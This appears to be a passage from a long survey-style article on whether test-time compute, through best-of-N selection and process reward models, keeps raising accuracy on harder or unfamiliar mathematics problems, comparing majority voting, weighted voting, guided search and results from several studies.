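# Does accuracy keep rising with test-time compute on harder and unfamiliar problems when a process reward model picks the answer?

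## Best-of-N selection, process reward models and shifted problem sets

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes N separate solutions to the same question, a second model scores each one, and the user gets the solution with the highest score. Researchers call the extra computation test-time compute because it happens after the question arrives rather than during training. The second model is often a process reward model (PRM), which scores every step of a solution. Most of the research uses mathematics problems, because a program can check final answers against a key and count how often the selected answer is correct.

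*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the success of such methods to coverage, the chance that at least one of the N solutions is correct, and to how reliably the final rule selects a correct solution. Sampling more solutions raises coverage on any problem that the generator (the model that writes the solutions) can solve at all. Whether it also raises the accuracy of the selected answer depends on the reward model, which is trained on a particular set of problems and solutions. Researchers disagree about what happens to accuracy on problems that are harder than the training problems or different from them.

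### From N solutions to one answer

Most later work follows the approach in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). They fine-tuned a generator from GPT-4 to write each reasoning step on its own line, and did not train it further. The generator produced 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. A PRM scored the solutions, and a program checked the final answer of the highest-scoring one. That answer was correct on 78.2% of the problems.

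This kind of test scores only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning counts as correct. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) annotated correct-answer solutions by hand and found that the share with flawed steps rose as the problems got harder. A PRM that rightly gives such solutions low scores can lose accuracy as a result.

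Majority voting needs no reward model and returns the most common final answer among the N solutions. It works well when correct solutions agree and wrong ones are spread across many answers. It fails when the generator makes one particular mistake more often than it reaches the correct answer, and more samples then make that mistake more likely to win. Best-of-N selects the solution with the highest reward-model score, so it can pick a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand samples. However, a single wrong solution with an undeserved high score can also be selected, and a larger N makes such a solution more likely to appear.

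Reward-weighted voting sits between the two. It adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_i=a]\;r(s_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of solution $s_i$ and $r(s_i)$ is its score. Suppose three solutions end in 14, with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and a fourth ends in 12 with a score of 0.9. Majority voting returns 14 and best-of-N returns 12. Weighted voting returns 14 because the scores for 14 add up to 1.3, compared with 0.9 for 12, but it would return 12 if the three scores for 14 were all 0.2.

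The weighting does not always help. Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement from it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found that it raised one generator's accuracy from 47.0% to 48.1% on MATH but lowered it from 93.3% to 92.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They attribute the drop to voting, which they say dilutes a reward model that is already strong on the task. The label "best-of-N" can also mislead, because Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, use it for curves produced with the weighted rule.

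Guided search uses the PRM's scores while the solutions are still unfinished. The commonest version is beam search, which Snell and colleagues run with two settings, the number of beams N and the width M. With N = 16 and M = 4 it goes like this:

1. The generator writes 16 candidate first steps.
2. The PRM scores them, and the program keeps the best N/M, here 4.
3. The generator writes M = 4 different next steps from each survivor, which brings the number back to 16.
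4. Scoring, cutting and branching repeat until the solutions end or 40 rounds have passed.
5. Weighted voting picks an answer from the N finished solutions.

Beam search avoids spending further computation on bad openings. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a PRM and test-time search reaches about the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics datasets. But beam search relies much more heavily on the scores than best-of-N does. Best-of-N uses them once, at the end, whereas beam search acts on them at every step, so a low score for a sound but unusual opening eliminates every solution that would have followed from it. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of scorer matters. When the score was perplexity (how improbable the text is under the generator itself),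 widening the beam to 4 lowered a Mistral generator's accuracy by 3.9 points. With a PRM as the scorer and nothing else changed, the same widening raised accuracy by 8.9 points, from 42.3% to 51.2%.

Results for best-of-N and guided search don't carry over from one to the other. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 generators from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that guided search beat best-of-N with the small models but did worse with the large ones.

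### How a PRM learns to score a step

A PRM is usually a language model fine-tuned on solutions in which every step has a label. The meaning of the score depends on whether people or a program produced the labels.

Lightman and colleagues paid people to label solution steps as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. The labellers could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, and for nearly all of the data they stopped at the first wrong step. The researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly, so the data contains many mistakes which that PRM had missed. A single GPT-4-based generator produced all of the solutions.

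Wang and colleagues used sampling instead of human annotators to label solution steps. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it and had another model, the "completer", write several continuations to the end. A program then counted how many reached the known answer. A hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. A soft label is the fraction that succeed, so 2 successes in 8 give a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.25. With 8 continuations per step, this produced labels for about 170,000 GSM8K solutions and 270,000 MATH solutions. When the researchers checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand, hard labels from 4 continuations were right 86% of the time. More continuations made the hard labels less accurate, because they gave a bad step more chances to be followed by the known answer by luck.

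With 0-or-1 labels from either source, training can minimise the same loss over the K steps of a solution:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[y_i\log r_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\big]$$

where $y_i$ is the label of step $i$ and $r_i$ the PRM's score for it. The loss is lowest when $r_i$ equals the average label of steps of that sort, so the score ends up meaning whatever the label meant. After training on human labels, it estimates the probability that the step is correct. After training on soft labels, it estimates the probability that a solution beginning this way will end in the right answer. Zhang and colleagues call this second kind of model a value model and argue that it is a different thing from a true PRM, though most papers use one name for both.

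Whether a step is correct can differ from whether it is likely to lead to the right answer. An incorrect step can still have good prospects if a later step repairs the error. The automatic method also labels a correct step 0 if the completer never solves the problem from there, which will happen more often when the training problems are harder for the completer. The estimate of a step's prospects therefore depends on which completer is used.

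Hard labels bring another distortion, because a step gets a 1 if any of its 8 continuations succeeds. Even if the completer succeeds from that step only one time in five, the step gets a 1 in 83% of cases. Zhang and colleagues tried stricter thresholds, but each one made their PRM worse.

Later PRMs differ in how they score steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative PRMs, which output a number directly, from generative PRMs, which write a critique of the step before scoring it.

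At test time, an outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution one score instead of scoring each step. Its training labels record only whether the final answer was right. These labels are easy to produce because a program can check the answers, but they don't show where a failed solution went wrong.

### Turning step scores into one score

Best-of-N compares solutions by a single score each, so a PRM's step scores have to be combined into one number. The three common rules use the product of the step scores, the minimum, or the score of the last step. The choice of rule can change which solution is selected. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, and another has six steps scored 0.8 each. The product (about 0.36 against 0.26) and the last step (0.9 against 0.8) favor the first solution, while the minimum (0.5 against 0.8) favors the second.

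| Rule | First solution | Second solution | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.36 | 0.26 | First |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.8 | Second |
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.8 | First |

The product penalizes the second solution partly for being longer, a bias that Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. They still used the product, but the choice made little difference in their case, with 78.2% for the product and 77.6% for the minimum.

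The method of combining step scores into one score for the solution matters more when a PRM is trained on automatic labels. Multiplying the scores gives a reasonable estimate that the whole solution is correct if each score is the chance that one step is correct. But if each score is the chance of eventual success, the last one already reflects every earlier step, and multiplying counts the same risk more than once. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on sampled continuations, while the product or minimum worked best for those trained on human or language-model judgments. Snell and colleagues, who used soft labels, also got the best results with the last step. However, the main comparison in Zhang and colleagues uses the product for every PRM, which probably somewhat understates the performance of those trained on continuations.

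### Coverage, selected accuracy and the selection gap

Imagine a generator that solves every problem in a set with probability 20%. The chance that 8 independent attempts all fail is $0.8^8$, or about 17%, so coverage at N = 8 is

$$1-(1-0.2)^8 \approx 83\%.$$

Coverage, often written as pass@8, is the accuracy best-of-8 would achieve with a perfect scorer, here 83%. A scorer that ranked solutions at random would return a correct one 20% of the time, the same as drawing one sample. Real reward models fall in between. If the PRM ranks a correct solution first in 60% of the cases where there is one, the selected accuracy (the share of problems where the returned solution is correct) is 0.6 × 83%, or about 50%. The selection gap is coverage minus selected accuracy, here 33 points.

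A large N can help most on hard problems, but picking a correct answer is also hardest there. At a success rate of 1% per sample, coverage is under 8% with 8 samples and reaches 92% only with 256. Those 256 samples contain two or three correct solutions on average, and the PRM has to rank one of them above about 250 wrong ones.

Real problem sets also mix easy problems with ones the generator has almost no chance of solving. A generator that always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest has the same 20% average, but its coverage stays at 20% no matter how many samples it draws. Measured coverage therefore rises more slowly than the formula gives for the average success rate.

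Zhang and colleagues report all three quantities for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math generator at N = 8. On OlympiadBench, a set of Olympiad-level problems, coverage was 59.6%, majority voting scored 44.4%, and their own 7-billion-parameter PRM, the best of its size, scored 47.6%. The gap between coverage and the PRM's score was therefore 12.0 points, compared with 4.0 on MATH and 1.0 on GSM8K. The gap would widen somewhat even if the PRM were no worse on harder problems, because on easy problems most of the candidates are correct and almost any choice will do.

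Small differences at N = 8 are also weak evidence of which PRM is better. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, compared nine PRMs with their own on OlympiadBench, using a generator from the same family. All ten scored between 45.9% and 48.4%, below the coverage of 60.3%. Their own PRM, trained without correctness labels, scored 47.1%.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar problem

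Every reward model scores text it has never seen. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so no training set can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. How much the new text differs from the training text, and in what way, is what matters. Researchers call data unlike the training data out-of-distribution (OOD), a label that covers at least three different situations.

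**Question shift** means that the test questions are in the same subject as the training questions but are harder or otherwise different. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give the standard example in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*. A PRM trained on PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, which take their questions from MATH and GSM8K, has to score solutions to Olympiad problems.

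**Generator shift** means that the PRM scores solutions from a model that solves problems differently from the one that produced its training data. Snell and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to score solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model. They found the data "largely ineffective", since even plain best-of-N turned up solutions that exploited the PRM's errors. They suspected that the cause was the difference between GPT-4's solutions, which make up PRM800K, and PaLM 2's. They didn't isolate the cause, but switched to labels generated automatically from PaLM 2's own continuations. Zhu and colleagues illustrate such differences with a puzzle about sums of pairs of numbers. GPT-4o analyses and calculates, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model sets up equations, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one tries out cases.

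**Domain shift** means that the questions come from a different subject than the PRM's training labels. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM, whose labels all concern mathematics, on recent Advanced Placement exams in chemistry and physics. This is a mild shift because those exams involve plenty of calculation, whereas law or programming would be much further from the training labels.

Shifts in the problem set and the generator often happen together. If a team moves from MATH to Olympiad problems and also picks a stronger generator to cope with them, and accuracy falls, the team can't tell which change caused the drop.

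The usual test sets, in rough order of distance from typical PRM training data, are these:

| Test set | Contents | Relation to PRM training data |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Among Math-Shepherd's training questions; easier than PRM800K's |
| MATH | Competition problems, mostly high-school level | Source of questions for both datasets |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad-level problems | Same subject, harder |
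| Omni-MATH | Olympiad-level problems from many branches of mathematics | Same subject, harder and broader |
| AIME | An annual US invitational contest with whole-number answers | Same subject, hard, with new questions every year |
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Different subjects |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems | Different subject, and the solution is a program |

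Whether AIME counts as a shifted problem set is debatable, because some of the problems in MATH come from older AIME papers. High coverage on GPQA is weak evidence that the generator can solve the problems, because each question has four options and blind guessing reaches 90% coverage in 8 tries.

### A gain at one N and a curve that keeps rising

$A(N)$ is the selected accuracy with N samples. A paper that finds $A(8)$ well above $A(1)$ has shown a gain, but to show that accuracy keeps rising it must also compare larger values of N, such as $A(64)$ with $A(16)$ and $A(256)$ with $A(64)$. In a hypothetical curve of 20%, 45%, 47% and 44% at N = 1, 8, 64 and 512, the first two points show a large gain, but accuracy barely changes between 8 and 64 samples and then falls. The same plot should include coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. If selected accuracy levels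 off because coverage has, extra samples are no longer solving new problems, and a reward model cannot fix that. If coverage is still rising, the fault is in selection. The plot should also include majority voting, which improves with N too and takes less compute.

Much of the evidence doesn't show how accuracy changes with N, the number of sampled solutions, on unfamiliar problems. Lightman and colleagues plotted accuracy across a range of N on MATH, where the lead of their process reward model (PRM) over majority voting widened as N grew. The PRM also beat voting on newer exams, but they reported only N = 100 there, so the result doesn't show whether accuracy was still rising with N.

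Most studies on this question use small open generators, such as the Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters that Gadetsky and colleagues tested. The leading models of 2026 do much of their extra reasoning inside one long answer, rather than by sampling many answers and choosing among them.

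## The view that gains carry over to harder and unfamiliar problems

On the optimistic view, a reward model can pick out good solutions to problems harder than any in its training data, because checking a solution takes less skill than writing one. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of this view. To supervise models on problems too hard for people to label, the paper proposes training a reward model on human-labeled solutions to easy problems, then using it to score solutions to the hard ones.

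### Why checking might stay easy when solving gets hard

A problem can be hard to solve even when each step of its solution is simple. Lightman and colleagues give the example of a MATH problem where the task is to find the value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. Their generator got it right in about two of 1,860 samples (0.1%), because a solver has to guess which trigonometric identities will help and in what order. But each step is a textbook identity or a line of algebra, and the PRM ranked a correct solution first. The researchers picked this example by hand, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens.

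Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, prove a version of the argument. They assume that a verifier can judge each step from the problem and the earlier steps alone, and that the generator writes a correct next step with at least some small probability. Filtering the generator's steps through a good verifier then raises the chance of a fully correct solution exponentially. To see the size of the effect, take a ten-step problem and a generator that gets each step right 20% of the time. Unaided, it succeeds about once in ten million attempts. With a perfect checker and up to 20 tries per step, it succeeds with probability

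$$(1-0.8^{20})^{10}\approx 89\%.$$

The checker doesn't have to know how to solve the problem, but it does have to be strict. If it accepts every correct step but also 5% of the wrong ones, only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83%, of the accepted steps are correct, and the chance that all ten are correct drops to about 16%. Balcan and colleagues call accepting a wrong step a soundness error and show that these errors govern how often the system produces wrong solutions. Rejecting a correct step usually does less harm, since the generator can try again.

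The guarantee from Balcan and colleagues applies to a verifier that keeps learning from the partial solutions its own verdicts lead to, whereas an ordinary PRM is trained once on a fixed dataset. They also prove that fixed-data training can make soundness errors much more frequent, because a verdict can push the generator towards kinds of mistakes that are rare in the data. The theorem therefore makes the optimistic view plausible, but it doesn't cover the PRMs people use.

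*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) makes a narrower formal argument that a model can learn to score correct answers above incorrect ones without learning to produce correct ones. One of its test tasks involves Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but finding one can take an enormous search.

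Results on real mathematics are more mixed. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts mark every step of 200 solutions that three leading models wrote for recent Olympiad-level problems. One of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, got only 4 of its 72 solutions fully correct. When it judged whole solutions, however, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and on incorrect ones) was 78%, where guessing gives 50%. The two figures are on different scales, but they fit the idea that a model can check proofs it could not write. Trained PRMs did much worse on these problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on an older test of finding the first wrong step, but 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

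*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that on problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were also better at verifying. On hard problems, extra solving ability brought no noticeable improvement in verification. The paper interprets this to mean that a model has to become good enough at solving such problems before it can verify them reliably. If that is right, checking gets hard at roughly the same difficulty as solving, so the gains may not carry over to harder problems.

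### A PRM on fresh exam questions

Lightman and colleagues ran an early test of a PRM on questions outside its training set. The questions came from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams and from the AMC 10 and 12, two US high-school mathematics competitions. The exams came out after OpenAI had compiled the pretraining data, so the model could not have memorised them. The generator wrote 100 solutions per question. The table shows the share of questions on which the outcome reward model (ORM), the PRM and majority voting each chose a correct final answer.

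| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

(The text of the paper gives the total as 224 questions, but the rows add up to 234 and the PRM's overall score fits the larger number.)

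The PRM scored highest on every exam. Overall, it selected the correct answer on about 27 more questions than majority voting did, and 17 of those were on the AMC. The AMC is the most familiar part of the test, because the PRM's training questions came from MATH, which draws on older AMC exams. On chemistry and physics, where the subject changes, the PRM's lead was 7 questions out of 105.

The ORM's results are arguably better evidence about distribution shift. The ORM beat majority voting on the AMC but lost to it on all three AP exams, including the two outside mathematics. This suggests that reward models trained on step labels carry over better than those trained on outcome labels, although the two models' training data also differed in other ways, which may be part of the reason.

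Lightman and colleagues claimed only that the process reward model tolerates "a modest amount of distribution shift", and their results support that. But they fixed N at 100 sampled solutions per problem on the exams, so those results don't show whether accuracy keeps rising with more samples.

They did plot accuracy by difficulty on MATH itself, sorting the test problems into fifths by how often the generator solved them. Extra samples helped most on the hardest fifth. On the easiest fifth, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of samples grew, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly, while the PRM's accuracy held steady. These curves are good evidence that selection can help on harder problems, but they don't show whether it helps on unfamiliar ones, because the PRM had trained on MATH problems of every difficulty.

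### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Sun and colleagues trained both the generators and the reward models only on easy problems. MATH grades problems from level 1 to 5, and they treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. The base models were Llemma 7B and 34B, open models specialised in mathematics. The team trained a PRM on the human step labels in PRM800K, an ORM on final answers, and a hybrid on both kinds of label, and then tested them on 500 MATH problems from all five levels.

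The 34B generator solved 24.8% of the test problems with a single answer. Majority voting raised that to 40.8% with 16 samples and 46.0% with 256. With 1,024 samples and a reward model to rank them, accuracy reached 52.5%. That result covers all 500 problems, including the easy ones, and uses four times as many samples as the 46.0% voting result. But gains from voting had already slowed, with the sixteenfold increase from 16 to 256 samples adding only 5.2 points.

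Weighted voting stayed more accurate than majority voting on the hard levels, 4 and 5, and its lead there was larger than on the easy levels. Sun and colleagues conclude that reward models generalize from easy to hard problems better than generators do. The reward model didn't have to be large, since the 7B one still improved the 34B generator.

In one of their examples, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel the length of a hallway, and the question is how long the hallway is. The correct answer is 10 metres. Of the sampled solutions, 139 gave 36 and only 99 gave 10, so majority voting chose the wrong answer. The scores added up to 11.3 for 36 and 23.7 for 10, so weighted voting chose the right one. This is a level 5 problem, but the majority's solution confuses units, a mistake that a reward model could well have learned to spot on easier problems.

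The most important limit on this result is that plain best-of-N only roughly matched majority voting. Sun and colleagues suspect over-optimisation, meaning that best-of-N selected wrong solutions that the reward model had scored too highly. Weighted voting protects against this because one inflated score rarely outweighs dozens of solutions that agree on another answer. The reward model's scores were therefore still informative on hard problems, but not reliable enough to pick the answer without voting.

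The experiment also changed only the difficulty of the questions. The generator had been fine-tuned on correct steps from PRM800K, the same dataset used to train the reward model, so it wrote in a style the reward model had been trained on. A team that uses an off-the-shelf PRM with a new generator doesn't have that advantage.

The results also provide little support for step labels in particular. The PRM classified steps as correct or incorrect more accurately than the ORM did (80.4% against 64.3%), but the ORM more accurately predicted whether a whole solution ended correctly (71.7% against 63.5%). When used to select answers, the two performed similarly, though the PRM did slightly better on hard problems and the hybrid clearly outperformed both. The hybrid generalized best in algebra and precalculus and worst in counting and probability.

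More samples could not help everywhere. Many level 5 problems had no correct solution even among 1,024 attempts.

Sun and colleagues repeated the exercise with programming problems from a collection called APPS, using an ORM trained on the introductory ones. Here they published both selected accuracy and coverage, which few papers do. These are the figures for the 34B generator on the 300 harder, interview-level problems, where a program has to pass every test:

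| Samples | Selected accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 8.7% | 10.7% |
| 16 | 10.7% | 18.3% |

Selected accuracy was still rising at 16 samples. But going from 4 to 16 samples raised coverage by 7.6 points and selected accuracy by only 2.0 points, so the reward model didn't pick a correct answer for most of the newly solvable problems.

### What has happened to the easy-to-hard claim since

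Both experiments used models that are now outdated. Pandit and colleagues report a score above 96.5% for GPT-5 Pro on AIME 2024, a contest harder than most of MATH, so Sun and colleagues' "hard" problems would be easy for a current generator. Evidence is mixed on the general claim that training on easy problems helps with hard ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that nearly every method of training on small planning problems improved results on larger ones, in line with Sun and colleagues, though accuracy still fell as the problems grew. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the examples in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had done on them, and found that training at one level of difficulty often helped little at others. Both works studied models that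 solve problems, and the optimistic view is that models that check solutions are different, so neither work settles whether that view is right.

*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. Its baselines include the 7B reward model from Sun and colleagues, which was trained only on levels 1 to 3. The reward model chose one of eight solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer generator than the one used earlier. It averaged 43.9% over six test sets, above the 41.0% of a single sample but below the 48.0% of majority voting, and it did not beat voting on any of the six. This was plain best-of-N, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier success with weighted voting, but it shows that much of that success came from the vote and perhaps from the matching generator.

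### R-PRM on six test sets

R-PRM, the reward model built by She et al., writes an analysis of each step before giving a yes-or-no verdict. To train it, they had Llama-3.3-70B analyse steps from PRM800K and kept the analyses whose verdicts matched the human labels. They then trained it further to favour analyses that end in the right verdict. At test time, R-PRM writes ten analyses per step and scores the step by the average probability of "yes".

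The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with eight candidates. In the guided search, the generator proposes eight continuations at each step and R-PRM keeps the best one.

| Test set | One sample | Majority of 8 | R-PRM, best-of-8 | R-PRM, guided search | Coverage at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 79.6 | 82.2 | 80.0 | 88.8 |
| College Math | 38.6 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 47.5 |
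| Minerva Math | 37.2 | 42.7 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 57.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.8 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 47.0 | 48.0 | 46.5 | 58.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.2 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Average | 41.0 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 49.4 | 61.4 |

Selecting answers with R-PRM gains 8.6 points over a single sample, with improvement on every test set, including the Olympiad problems. This supports the view that selection helps on problems harder than those the PRM was trained on. But majority voting, which uses no reward model, achieves most of the same gain. R-PRM solves two more problems than voting on the 200 OlympiadBench problems tested. On AIME, both methods solve 6 of 30 problems, and guided search solves 5. The largest gain over voting is from guided search on AMC 2023, at 12.5 points, or 5 of the 40 problems.

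The comparison also leaves out the computation used for scoring. Eight solutions of ten steps each would need 800 written analyses, and the same computation would allow a majority vote over many more solutions. But R-PRM was the only one of the ten PRMs in the comparison whose best-of-8 average beat majority voting, so writing out the analysis does seem to help.

All of these results use eight candidates. She and colleagues plot a curve for the number of analyses per step, not the number of candidates. Going from two analyses to four raised R-PRM's score for locating errors from 62.8 to 67.6. Whether more analyses would also make it worthwhile to sample 64 or 256 candidates remains untested.

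### PRISM and the refinement of a pool

PRISM, a method from March 2026, uses step scores to improve solutions as well as to choose among them. It belongs to a family often called Deep Think, in which a model writes several solutions and then revises them over several rounds. PRISM starts with ten solutions and runs five rounds:

1. A scorer marks each step as correct, neutral or wrong, checks the final answer, and turns the marks into a score between 0 and 1.
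2. If a few solutions hold most of the total weight, the program resamples the pool, copying high scorers and dropping low ones, with a cap on the number of copies.
3. The model rewrites each solution using the scorer's comments. Occasionally it tries a fresh approach instead.
4. The program always keeps a rewrite that scores at least as high as the original. It keeps a worse one with probability $(s'/s)^{1.25}$, where $s$ is the old score and $s'$ the new one, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 survives 42% of the time.

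The answer with the largest total score wins at the end. In the main tests the open model gpt-oss-20b did all the writing, scoring and rewriting. Accuracy, averaged over three runs, came out as follows:

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 58.9 | 44.4 | 59.7 |
| Majority vote over 10 | 76.7 | 58.9 | 65.8 |
| Step-score vote over the same 10 | 77.8 | 59.7 | 64.7 |
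| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 87.8 | 77.8 | 68.6 |
| PRISM | 90.0 | 75.4 | 71.4 |

HMMT is a hard mathematics tournament for students. The GPQA figures cover 120 of that benchmark's science questions. Recursive Self-Aggregation is a rival method that repeatedly merges solutions into new ones without using step scores.

PRISM's gains over majority voting are large, and they hold on science questions as well as mathematics. Using the step scores only to choose among the original ten solutions (third row) did about as well as majority voting, slightly better on the two mathematics contests and slightly worse on GPQA, so nearly all of the improvement came from rewriting. Rewriting without step scores did almost as well as PRISM on AIME and better on HMMT. Its estimated cost for the three test sets was \$4.03, compared with \$6.76 for PRISM and \$0.87 for majority voting.

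Another problem with using PRISM as evidence that trained PRMs carry over is that its scorer is a general language model prompted to audit each step, not a trained PRM. It therefore has no set of labelled problems that AIME or GPQA could differ from. The score also depends mostly on the scorer's judgment of the final answer. A solution gets at most 0.3 if the scorer rejects its answer, however good the steps look, and at least 0.5 if the scorer accepts it.

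PRISM's compute-accuracy plots compare methods, with each point showing one method's accuracy and tokens per question at one setting. PRISM has the highest accuracy on AIME and GPQA, but the plots don't show how its accuracy changes with a bigger budget. The plots of pool quality by round give more direct evidence. The share of correct solutions in PRISM's pool rose steadily over the five rounds, while under most methods without step scores it fluctuated or fell. By the last rounds, the scores were nearly equal across the pool and resampling had almost stopped, so the scores may have had little further effect.

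PRISM also did better with stronger verifiers. When a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the solutions, accuracy rose if a 14- or 30-billion-parameter model scored them, and the largest gains came when the verifier was bigger than the generator. This is encouraging for anyone who has a strong verifier, but it is weaker support for the idea that checking is easier than solving, since the larger model could presumably have solved many of the problems itself.

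On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, PRISM scored 80.3% on one version and 72.8% on a later one, compared with 74.2% and 71.1% for Recursive Self-Aggregation. PRISM could also run candidate solutions on public test cases, so these results don't establish how much the step scores contributed or whether a PRM trained on mathematics transfers to code.

### Rising curves and single budgets

Sorted by what each experiment varied, the evidence for the optimistic view looks like this:

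| Experiment | Compute tested | Result on harder or unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues, exams | 100 samples | Gain at one budget |
| Sun and colleagues, MATH levels 4–5 | Up to 1,024 samples | Rising curve with weighted voting; plain best-of-N only about level with majority voting |
| Sun and colleagues, APPS | 1, 4 and 16 samples | Rising curve, but slower than coverage; uses an ORM |
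| She and colleagues, six test sets | 8 candidates | Gain at one budget, small next to majority voting |
| PRISM | 10 solutions, five rounds | Pool improves with each round; no curve over pool size |

Only the experiment on MATH levels 4 and 5 tests a trained PRM up to large N on problems harder than those in its training set. The result supports this view, but the problems came from the same collection as the training set, the generator's style was familiar to the PRM, and the selection rule still included voting.

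Newer work also often lacks accuracy curves on harder or unfamiliar problems. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) tests best-of-N at 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 samples with six generators, but only on MATH500, and it reports the average over the five sample sizes. A reward model that peaks at 16 samples and then declines could have the same average as one that improves up to 128. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) is an exception, with curves on unfamiliar test sets for a PRM that generates written reasoning before scoring.

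## The view that gains shrink, stop or reverse as compute grows

Most of the optimistic results come from a single budget, such as 8 or 100 samples. Researchers who doubt that the gains continue have looked at larger budgets, where extra samples help less and less and sometimes reduce accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that beyond roughly 64 to 256 samples, the reward model's errors dominate and accuracy levels off or falls.

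Much of the evidence comes from problems similar to those in the reward model's training data. If accuracy reaches a ceiling even on these problems, there is little reason to expect a higher ceiling on unfamiliar ones.

### Best-of-N on familiar problems

The clearest and oldest evidence of a decline comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the GSM8K word problems. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each one, and labelled every solution by whether it reached the right final answer. They then trained a second model of the same size, the verifier, to predict those labels. The verifier makes a prediction after every token, so it produces running scores like a PRM, but it is trained on final-answer labels like an ORM.

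Accuracy on the test problems rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly eventually outweighs the benefit of searching (a later section covers the mathematics). Distribution shift doesn't explain the fall, because the training and test problems came from the same dataset, the same generator wrote all the solutions, and the verifier started from the generator's own weights.

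Two other results from the same work suggest that the verifier's judgments were fairly shallow. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics instead of checking solutions thoroughly. Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the answer also worked better than taking the top one, so the verifier did not reliably rank a correct solution first. The best number of votes was 3 to 5 with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200.

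The decline came late, though. Cobbe and colleagues used 100 samples in most of their experiments because that already captured most of the benefit.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, went much further and drew 10,000 solutions per problem. They used 128 test problems from MATH and compared three ways of choosing an answer: majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model called ArmoRM, and voting weighted by ArmoRM's scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator, the largest improvement that any of them made after that was less than one point:

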